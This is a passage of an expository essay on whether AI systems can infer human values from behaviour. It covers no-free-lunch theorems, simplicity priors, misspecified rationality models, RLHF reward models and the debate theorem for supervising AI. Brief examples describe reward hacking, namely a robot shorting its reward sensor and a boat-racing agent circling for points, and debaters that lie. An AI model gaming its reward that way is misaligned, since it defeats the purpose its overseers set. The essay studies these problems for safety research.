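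An observer learns that Nora drinks tea in the morning and coffee in the evening. A planner that turns a given reward function into this policy can assign any of the four possible policies to each of the other 15 reward functions. There are therefore 4¹⁵ such planners, exactly a quarter of the total. This holds for every reward function, including the one under which she would prefer the opposite. If the observer starts out thinking that all planners are equally likely, whatever the reward function, then Nora's policy has a probability of 1/4 under each reward function, and seeing it doesn't change the observer's beliefs about her rewards.

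If we remove the planner that ignores its input and always returns Nora's policy, the count falls from 4¹⁵ to 4¹⁵ − 1 for every reward function, so the observer still learns nothing.

Now suppose the observer allows only two kinds of planner. There is a 90 percent chance that Nora chooses whatever gives her the most reward, and a 10 percent chance that she chooses whatever gives her the least. In either case, she is equally likely to choose either drink when their rewards are tied.

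| What the reward function favours | Number of reward functions | Probability of Nora's policy, all planners equally likely | Probability of Nora's policy, maximiser 90%, minimiser 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual drink at both times | 1 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Her actual drink at one time, a tie at the other | 4 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| A tie at both times | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Her actual drink at one time, the other drink at the other | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
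| The other drink at one time, a tie at the other | 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| The other drink at both times | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Nora's behaviour now favours the hypothesis that she likes what she drinks over the hypothesis that she dislikes it by 9 to 1. If the observer began by giving each reward function a probability of 6.25 percent, the probability of the one in the first row rises to 22.5 percent and that of the one in the last row falls to 2.5 percent.

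The 9 to 1 figure is just the observer's initial odds on the two kinds of planner. If those odds had been even, Nora's behaviour would not have helped to distinguish liking from disliking, though it would still have ruled out the two reward functions in the fourth row. Observing more behaviour cannot improve the odds either, because the observer already knows everything Nora would do. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data can change the theories' relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice because either theory will do for making predictions. It does matter with preferences, because a machine designed to help Nora would offer her more of what she drinks under one reward function and less under the other.

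### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 shows that every reward function is *possible*. Whether behaviour is evidence about the reward function depends on how probable the planners are, which the theorem doesn't address. Suppose the observer assigns 99 percent probability to the two kinds of planner above, in the same proportions, and spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over all 4.3 billion planners. Every reward function is then compatible with Nora's behaviour, as in the theorem, but the evidence that she likes what she drinks is still about 8.8 to 1. The power-seeking theorem had a similar gap between counting permutations and assigning them probabilities.

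Armstrong and Mindermann express the point with a formula. The probability of seeing a policy, given a reward function, is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p).

Since a planner either turns R into π or doesn't, this is the total probability of the planners that do. It has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner. (The formula also takes for granted that how a person plans is independent of what she wants.)

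Filling the gap by making all planners equally likely amounts to a strong claim about people. Only 65,536 of the 4.3 billion planners give Nora a reward-maximising policy whatever her rewards are. An observer who treats all planners alike therefore assumes only a one in 65,536 chance that she is reliably rational, even about tea and coffee, which few people believe about anyone they know.

### The cost of acting on the wrong reward function

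A machine that cannot identify a person's reward function might still find a cautious policy that does reasonably well under every reward function the person might have. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this has limits, using a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). That paper studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

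The theorem concerns *regret*, the difference between the true reward an agent gets and what it would have got from the best policy for the world it is actually in. It states that if the true rewards could be anything and the signal could distort them in any way, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest possible regret.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, much as the power-seeking proof pairs reward functions. In the mirror world, a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, and the distortion changes so that the robot's sensor shows the same readings. The robot can't tell which world it is in, so it behaves the same way in both. Suppose it has ten steps. In one world, each step in the shower is worth 1 and each step baking cakes is worth 0, and in the other these values are reversed. If the robot spends k steps in the shower, its regret is 10 − k in the first world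 and k in the second. These add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5. The general proof applies the same argument to the best and worst totals available in any environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that knowing nothing about a person's reward function is equivalent to having a signal with arbitrary distortion. The mirror image of R is then −R, and by Theorem 1 both are compatible with what the person does. Their introduction calls the potential regret "near-maximal". That is right for a robot that commits fully to one guess, since it could lose all 10 in the example. For policies in general, including cautious ones, the result guarantees only that the potential regret is at least half the maximum.

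The bound concerns the worst case, so it doesn't depend on evidence about what the owner wants. Suppose the robot has good reason to be 90 percent sure that its owner wants cakes. If it bakes for all ten steps, its expected regret is 1, whereas dividing its time equally gives a regret of 5 whatever the owner wants. Dividing the time still has the better worst case, since baking throughout could give a regret of 10. The bound is true here, but it would be a poor guide to what the robot should do. It shows that no policy is safe against every possible reward function, but a designer who can rule some of them out, or show that they are improbable, can do better.

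### Other no-free-lunch theorems, and Hume

The name "no free lunch" comes from theorems about learning and optimisation, the best known of which are David Wolpert and William Macready's (1997). Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, summarise them as showing that no algorithm does better than any other when we average its performance evenly over all possible problems of a given type. For instance, if every way of labelling a set of pictures is equally likely, the labels an algorithm has seen don't help it predict the rest. Lattimore and Hutter trace this to the even average. On the same assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

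The calculation about Nora has the same structure, with planners in place of labellings. But an observer who makes a bad assumption about Nora's planner may predict every drink correctly and never find out, while a bad assumption about the sky will be discovered tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter also mention that some uneven distributions give no free lunch either, if they are symmetric in the right way. Even odds on the maximiser and the minimiser are an example, since they leave Nora's likes and dislikes indistinguishable. So the observer's assumptions have to break the symmetry between R and −R, and considering some planners more likely than others isn't enough to do that.

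Armstrong and Mindermann also present their theorem as an instance of the problem, raised by David Hume, that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In their version, the person's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". The comparison helps explain why more observation doesn't help, but it is looser than they suggest. What Nora likes to drink is arguably an ordinary fact about her, even if her behaviour doesn't settle it, and someone could hold this view while accepting every line of the proof. Whether a machine *ought* to give her what she likes is a further question, which the theorem doesn't address.

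### Why a trivial proof can matter

Armstrong and Mindermann label the proof "Trivial proof" and write that the result is "not surprising" when nothing has been assumed about the planner. In one of the anonymous reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published, the reviewer saw little novelty in this part of the paper, because the planner plays the same role as the distorted signal in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put less emphasis on it. Another reviewer commented that ambiguity about rewards was already well known, and that existing methods perform well enough despite it.

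That last comment is fair if the aim is to match an expert's performance, since all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour. It is less reassuring if the aim is to improve on what people do, because a machine that mistakes a person's errors for her wishes will help her make those errors.

A third reviewer thought the paper gave researchers a theoretical reason to model human irrationality. On this reading, the theorem is useful because of its simplicity. Theorem 1 shows that even a powerful system with plenty of data can't learn people's biases and values together from behaviour alone, without being told anything about either. Somebody has to supply a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about a person's rationality or values that observing her behaviour cannot provide. The theorem applies to human observers too. People constantly judge what others want, and often agree, so Armstrong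 and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions of this kind.

Both readings seem right, because they answer different questions. The reviewer who found little novelty was judging the mathematics, and a result can add little to mathematics while still correcting a mistake that people are likely to make. Someone reading a proof for its hypotheses may see how little it contains and wrongly conclude that the result is unimportant. Length is a poor guide to how much a proof contains. Everitt and colleagues' proof takes most of a page of algebra, but they too call their result "not surprising", because allowing every distortion removes any connection between the signal and the truth. They value the result because it gives researchers a reason to specify that connection. They then assume that some states give trustworthy readings and that only a limited number of the others do not. They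 reject the more obvious assumption that readings are always nearly right, because it fails in their own examples. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

The proof applies equally to people and thermostats because it uses no knowledge of either, so it does not show that human values are unknowable. An observer who knows something about how people make choices can exclude some planners, or consider them unlikely, and is then no longer in the situation the theorem describes. It is difficult to state that knowledge precisely enough for a machine to use it. Armstrong and Mindermann devote most of their paper to arguing that a general preference for simple explanations is not enough.

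## Adding assumptions that make values inferable

The fourth step is to add assumptions back, weakest first, until the result changes. Armstrong and Mindermann start with Occam's razor, the principle that if two explanations fit the facts equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be true. This assumption isn't specific to people, and it is enough to escape most no-free-lunch theorems, since the hypothesis that the sky will stay blue is simpler than the hypothesis that it will turn green tomorrow.

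Their measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list of results will print it. For a person's behaviour, the relevant program is the shortest one that produces both her planner and her reward function.

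### Three explanations that are too simple

Every policy has three compatible explanations that take hardly more programming than the policy itself. For Nora, who drinks tea in the morning and coffee in the evening, they are:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She doesn't care what she drinks |
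| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the drink she has, 0 for the other | She always gets exactly what she wants |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the drink she has, 0 for the other | She always gets the drink she dislikes |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. A machine using the greedy explanation would treat every mistake Nora makes as something she wanted, and one using the anti-greedy explanation would swap her drinks.

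Two propositions concern how simple such pairs are. In both, two pairs have "comparable complexity" if their complexities differ by at most some number of bits, c.

In a c-reasonable programming language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy (Proposition 7).

Proposition 8 states that in such a language, if a planner p and a reward function R explain the policy, then −p and −R also explain it, with comparable complexity. The planner −p maps each reward function to the policy that p would produce for its negative, so the two minus signs cancel.

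A language is *c-reasonable* if converting any planner-reward pair into its double negation, or into one of the degenerate pairs for the same policy, adds at most c bits to the shortest program. The proof of Proposition 7 converts the simplest compatible pair, and by hypothesis the result is at most c bits longer. The same argument proves Proposition 8. Because applying the double negation again restores the original pair, the difference there is at most c bits in either direction.

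Both propositions therefore depend on the hypothesis about the language, which comes close to restating them. This does little harm here, because the hypothesis is easy to check for ordinary languages. A greedy planner needs only a loop over the actions and a comparison, and a negation needs a couple of minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the hypothesis fails for some languages. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 encodes the true explanation of human behaviour and every other explanation is enormously long, but they would have to know the true explanation already. It is an open problem which languages count as reasonable in general, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave the choice of c to intuition.

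Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. A penalty on running time might count against the greedy planner, which has to run Nora's policy once for each drink to find the one with the reward. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself, so the penalty wouldn't rule it out. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it wouldn't exclude a mixture that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the others.

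### What a few bits are worth

The usual way to turn complexity into probability is to give an explanation of K bits a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. A difference of c bits then shifts the odds by a factor of up to 2^c. That maximum is 2 for one bit and 1,024 for ten bits, which is little more than the length of one typed character. Just over three bits would match the 9 to 1 odds that came from assuming Nora is probably a maximiser.

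So "comparable complexity" is compatible with strong evidence. Proposition 8 doesn't establish that an observer who uses Occam's razor will be undecided about whether Nora likes what she drinks, because that would require c to be close to zero.

But we still can't use simplicity to find out what people want. The few bits that separate an explanation from its double negation come from the programming language, and nothing about Nora makes them favour the truth. If a language had a shorter command for "minimise" than for "maximise", its users could conclude that people hate what they choose. An observer who picks a language because it gives the sensible answer is implicitly making a normative assumption.

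The same gap matters more for Proposition 7. If the sensible explanation of Nora were the simplest of all, the degenerate ones could be only ten bits longer and still be 1,024 times less likely. To conclude that Occam's razor favours degenerate explanations, Armstrong and Mindermann also need sensible explanations to be much more complex. If the sensible explanations were 100 bits longer, the odds against them would be about 10³⁰ to 1, and a margin of ten bits would make no practical difference.

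### Are sensible explanations more complex?

That further claim is the paper's Conjecture 9, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it only qualitatively. They call an explanation reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They don't define this formally, and say that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem.

They argue partly from the detail of human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to include the size of every such effect. However, a complete policy already records what a person would pay after seeing each number, and leaves open only which of those prices was the mistake.

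Their better argument is that people disagree about which explanations of behaviour are sensible. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one sensible explanation therefore requires knowing whose judgement to use, and when. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes.

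But disagreement supports a weaker claim than the conjecture. If a million explanations of Nora were sensible, most would take about 20 bits to single out, but the simplest might take far fewer. The conjecture covers every sensible explanation, and an observer would need only one. The conjecture may well be true, but it is a carrying hypothesis for the claim that Occam's razor leads to degenerate explanations. The more modest claim, that simplicity provides no principled way to tell a reward function from its negative, doesn't depend on it.

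### Noisy rationality

The next assumption to try is about people. Most methods for inferring rewards assume either that the person acts optimally or that she is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that she takes better actions more often. The probability of an action a is proportional to

e^(βQ(a)),

where Q(a) is the total expected reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliable she is. With β = 1, if tea is worth 1 more than coffee, Nora chooses tea 73 percent of the time. Her choices then reveal which drink she prefers and how strongly. The model excludes people who minimise their reward, so the no-free-lunch conclusion gives way immediately.

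A much weaker assumption would have been enough. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study an observer with unlimited data who assumes one model of rationality while the person follows another. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to learn a reward function with the right optimal policies if and only if the person takes the best actions most often in every state, no matter by how much. A technical condition also requires her to take every action at least occasionally.

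The small added assumption that changes the result is that what a person does most often is best by her own standards. This is plausible for tea and coffee, but it fails for someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, an example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). An observer who relied on the assumption would conclude that she wants to smoke.

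An observer needs stronger assumptions to learn more than the best action. The learned reward function ranks every policy correctly, including the bad ones, only if the person is actually Boltzmann-rational, although the observer can be wrong about β. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee if the person departs from it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar limit for an agent that is still learning. An observer who assumes only that the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero can infer the preferred action in each state, but in general nothing else. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead lets the observer bound the error in the inferred rewards.

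### When the observer misjudges someone's patience

A model of rationality also includes a discount factor, and an error in it can go unnoticed and produce a wrong reward function. Suppose a person can have a biscuit now or a cake in two days. The biscuit is worth 1 to her and the cake 3, but her discount factor is 0.5 per day, so the delayed cake is worth only 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 now. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she picks the biscuit 56 percent of the time.

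An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 has to explain the same 56 percent. To do so, 0.81 times the cake's value must equal 0.75, so the observer infers that the cake is worth only 0.93. This model predicts her choices perfectly, but a machine that relied on it and could serve either one immediately would bring her the biscuit.

| Her discount factor | Real value of the cake | Assumed discount factor | Inferred value of the cake |
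|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.51 | 2.88 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.56 |

In the last row, the observer mistakes a patient person for an impatient one, and so attributes her willingness to wait to a strong liking for cake. Given her real patience, the inferred value makes the cake worth 2.89 after two days. A machine using this value would therefore have her wait for the cake, although she slightly prefers the biscuit.

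Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Their Theorem 3.7 covers nearly every natural model of how rewards lead to behaviour. If the observer is wrong about the discount factor, or about how actions lead from state to state, the learned reward function is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies. They call this "quite surprising", since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

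The theorem requires the optimal policies to match exactly. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount factor will usually give a nearly correct answer, as in the second row of the table, but leave this for later work. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that small, adversarially chosen biases can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. They also identify assumptions under which the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. If those assumptions hold, the second result matters more in practice, because improving a model of human behaviour also improves the inferred rewards.

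An observer can also measure patience by varying the delay. If the cake arrives after one day, waiting for it is worth 1.5 to the impatient person, and she picks it 62 percent of the time. If it is worth 1.5 after one day and 0.75 after two, her discount factor is 0.5 and the cake's value without delay is 3. This calculation still assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational and that the observer knows β.

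### What a correct model leaves open

Even an observer with a correct model and perfect knowledge of the policy cannot always recover the rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping its actions random. Such an agent behaves much like a Boltzmann-rational one. By their Theorem 1, the observer can pick any number v(s) for how good each state is, and exactly one reward function will fit both those numbers and the policy:

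f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′, and the sum is over all s′. Counting explains why. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n unknowns. In Nora's case there are four rewards and two observed probabilities, so two numbers remain free.

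A noisy version of the robot in the small house shows what can go undetected because of these free numbers. Suppose the robot gets an extra reward of 4.5 for stepping onto the stairs and an extra penalty of 5 for climbing from the stairs to the attic. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel when the robot decides in the hall, since 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it is rewarded for stepping onto the stairs. With a discount factor of 0.5, they add up to 4.5 − 2.5 = 2, and the robot heads for the attic more often.

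Cao and colleagues use this kind of difference to recover the reward function up to a constant, by observing the agent under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments are not different enough if some set of extra rewards, like those on the stairs, would not change the agent's behavior in either. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports a similar condition for agents that care about one another, whose rewards remain ambiguous unless the observer sees them in several different groups.

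Some ambiguity about the reward function is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what various kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function, even in unlimited quantities, and how this affects its later uses. The hidden rewards on the stairs don't matter to someone planning for the same robot in the same house, but they matter if the robot's discount factor changes.

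These theorems are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's because each assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. That assumption rules out ambiguity about the agent's rationality. The theorems remove only the ambiguity that comes from seeing the agent in too few situations, which was already removable.

### Modelling particular biases

Noise is a poor model of mistakes that people make repeatedly in the same direction. Evans and colleagues therefore model two departures from rationality, false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. A hyperbolic discounter might multiply the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + d). She then takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 to her. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day arrives, she switches to the $100.

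In Evans and colleagues' main example, a walker looks for somewhere to eat. If she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind on the way, she takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in to the temptation to eat there. If she does foresee it, she takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program starts with a range of possible preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, and updates their probabilities as it receives the walker's choices.

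In one test the walker chose donuts two times out of three, but the program still gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts and treated one of her choices as noise. People reason in a similar way to the program. When 120 people rated explanations for the two walks, their top-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for the short route and avoiding temptation for the long one.

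The program's answer depends on its starting probabilities, and 0.59 is only slightly better than even. The answer also depends on how Evans and colleagues define the walker's preference, which they take to be the option with the greater total utility, ignoring delay. Someone who thought her wishes in the moment should be respected could accept the whole model of her behaviour and still bring her a donut. The normative assumption includes both the list of biases and the decision to call them biases.

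### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner itself. They generated mazes on a 14-by-14 grid, each with seven squares carrying rewards or penalties, and simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator: an optimal agent, two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted agent, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and a noisy version of each. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrators' planning, then worked backwards through it to find the rewards.

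They knew that data alone could not be enough to infer the demonstrator's rewards, and that assuming the demonstrator plans the same way in every maze still wouldn't separate R from −R. So they tried two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the network the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes and had it infer the rest. In the other, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, and first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent.

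Each score below is the reward a perfect planner would obtain using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The scores are averaged over the twelve demonstrators.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0 |
| Assume the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner from mazes with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4 |
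| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6 |

Learning the biases was better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with help. The neural network also planned less well than an exact algorithm. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact algorithm scored 98.1 and the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning, but their results are more favorable to learning than this conclusion suggests. Over all twelve demonstrators, the exact algorithm averaged only 71.9, because it did very badly with some of the noisy ones.

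The 2.6 in the last row illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem. The network without the near-optimal start was better at predicting behaviour. In new mazes it predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6 percent for the network that had the start. But its model of what the demonstrator wanted was nearly worthless. Its score was 2.6 for every demonstrator, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on the behaviour, as with the indifferent planner. The normative assumption that made the difference was the choice of starting point, which is easy to overlook in a description of an algorithm.

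All these demonstrators were simulated, so the researchers knew their true rewards. With people, the known-rewards approach needs an activity whose aim is obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses research on professional tennis players, who can reasonably be assumed to want to win. From that assumption and the players' serves, researchers could infer how likely the players thought each strategy was to succeed. Few decisions that people might want a machine's help with have such a clear aim.

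### Why better prediction is not enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano anticipated this difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and he thinks it is wide open.

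He argues that a perfectly accurate model of an expert only reproduces her behaviour, mistakes included. To do better than her, a machine needs a model of her errors, which determines what parts of her behaviour to discard. This model, he writes, "isn't an afterthought—it's the main affair". We can't judge it by its accuracy, for the same reason that watching Nora for longer couldn't settle what she likes.

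Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that cognitive science will supply the missing model, since the question may turn out not to be well defined. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue on their behalf. A commenter under the post suggested that a machine unsure of someone's preferences could default to preserving her ability to act for herself, which may be a good rule but is also a normative assumption.

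Another way to make values inferable is to use evidence other than behaviour. In the poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, Alice calls either because she wants Bob's money or because she wants to flatter him by losing. They give two short programs she might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both call in this hand, but anyone who read them could tell which Alice wants money.

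The theorem doesn't apply here, because it concerns an observer who sees only the policy. But the reader of the programs assumes that names such as "card estimate" mean what they appear to mean. A human brain has no such labels, so someone would have to work out what its parts represent and then decide which of them count as wants.

### Reward models trained on human preferences

Developers of large language models mostly learn rewards from comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the responses they choose, and developers then train the language model to score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes this from inverse reinforcement learning, because RLHF aims to learn from people's judgements, not to explain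 their behaviour. The distinction is fair, but judging is also a behaviour, and treating judgements as evidence of quality requires an assumption about how people judge.

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality for a choice between two items. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward. If A's reward is higher by 1.1, she chooses it about 75 percent of the time. Her errors are random, and she makes fewer of them when the difference is large. If the people making the comparisons reliably preferred confident answers to correct ones, the reward model would learn that confidence is valuable, and it would fit the data perfectly.

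Formal guarantees for RLHF can leave this question outside the theorem. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) assumes that a linear reward model captures the "preference signal". A proof from this assumption can establish how well an algorithm recovers the signal, but it takes a separate bridge claim to connect the signal to what people want.

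*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines a more specific assumption, that people compare two examples of an agent's behaviour only by what happened in them. They may also consider what they expect the agent to do after training. Someone might prefer one path because she believes the trained agent will follow it perfectly, but the result could be catastrophic if the agent can't. In a human study, changing participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities had a statistically significant effect on their preferences.

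Combining several people's judgements requires a further assumption. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can agree with all three majorities, since A would have to score higher than itself. Dong and Yu (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that a reward model scores each response using only a learned summary of its features, so the summary affects which responses the model can tell apart and which conflicts it can detect. A coarser summary could hide the cycle by treating A, B and C as the same response, but the three people would still disagree about which they wanted.

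## Asking what debaters must compute in the debate theorem

Comparing two responses produces a useful reward only if the person comparing them can tell which is better. This gets harder as AI systems take on work that people can't check, such as a proof thousands of pages long. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to judge such work. Two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and the winner gets the reward.

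The proposal rests on what they call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, but they also support it with a theorem about debaters who play optimally. A theorem that assumes optimal play calls for the fifth step of the examination, asking what the players would have to compute.

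### What a limited judge can check

The theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Computer scientists roughly define feasible computation this way. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes, and Irving and colleagues describe several of these classes by how much help such a judge needs.

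| What the judge receives | Example of a question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Is this number prime? | P |
| The question and one suggested solution | Does this number have a factor smaller than k? | NP |
| A suggestion and one reply to it | Is there a holiday destination that beats every alternative? | The second level of the "polynomial hierarchy" |
| Polynomially many suggestions and replies | Can the first player force a win at Go, with a limit on the number of turns? | PSPACE |

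In the second row, finding a factor might take an astronomically long time, but the judge can check a proposed factor with a single division. In the third row, a judge who can only compare two destinations can still find the best of thousands. The first debater has to name the best one, because if they name any other, the second debater names a better one and wins.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a computer could count the primes below a 100-digit number by checking the numbers one at a time, keeping only the current number and the tally in memory, but it would never finish in practice.

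### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Irving and colleagues states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

The proof starts from a textbook result. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time check H such that the answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

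In words, there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, for which the check succeeds. Irving and colleagues turn this formula into a game. The first debater chooses x₀, x₂ and the other "there exists" moves, and tries to make H output 1. The second debater chooses the "for every" moves and tries to make it output 0. At the end, the judge computes H once.

If the answer is "yes", the first debater has a winning reply to everything the second might say. If it is "no", the second debater has a winning reply to everything the first might say. The debater defending the correct answer therefore wins under optimal play, and the judge learns the answer without searching through the possible debates.

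The theorem relies on optimal play at the step where the formula becomes a game. The formula requires only that a winning move exist, but in the game a debater has to find it. This is demanding, because deciding whether the first debater has a winning strategy is the same as answering the original question. A system that could always play optimally could therefore solve any problem in PSPACE by itself.

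The theorem isn't circular, though, since it concerns what a weak judge can learn from debaters who already have this ability and might lie. A sceptic who thinks people can never supervise anything much cleverer than themselves would have to explain why this case is different. But the theorem assumes that the honest debater will find the winning moves, so it can't persuade someone who doubts that she will.

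The order of the quantifiers also matters, because the theorem allows a different judge for each problem, chosen to suit it, while people who run real debates have to use human judges as they are. To apply the theorem, they must also assume that a person can carry out the required check without error.

### Counting primes by debate

An example from Irving and colleagues shows how differently the theorem treats the judge and the debaters. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, of which 95 are no greater than 500. Suppose a liar claims that there are 169. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to 169. Her opponent chooses the half where her number is wrong, and she then has to divide that half in the same way. If she is always too high by one, the debate might go like this:

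| Round | Disputed range | Primes claimed | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–1,000 | 169 | 168 |
| 1 | 501–1,000 | 74 | 73 |
| 2 | 751–1,000 | 37 | 36 |
| 3 | 751–875 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 814–875 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 845–875 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 861–875 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 869–875 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 869–872 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 871–872 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 871 | 1 | 0 |

After ten rounds, the liar has to claim that 871 is prime. The judge finds that it is 13 × 67 and declares the opponent the winner. The judge has done ten additions and one primality test, without needing to know how many primes there are up to 1,000 or in any other range.

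For the primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, the judge's work hardly grows, because each round halves the range and about 332 rounds are enough. At a minute a round, the debate would take about five and a half hours.

The honest debater's work grows enormously. She must know the correct total at the start and, in each round, which half contains the error. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the limit, or 10⁵⁰ steps here. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need more than 10²⁴ years.

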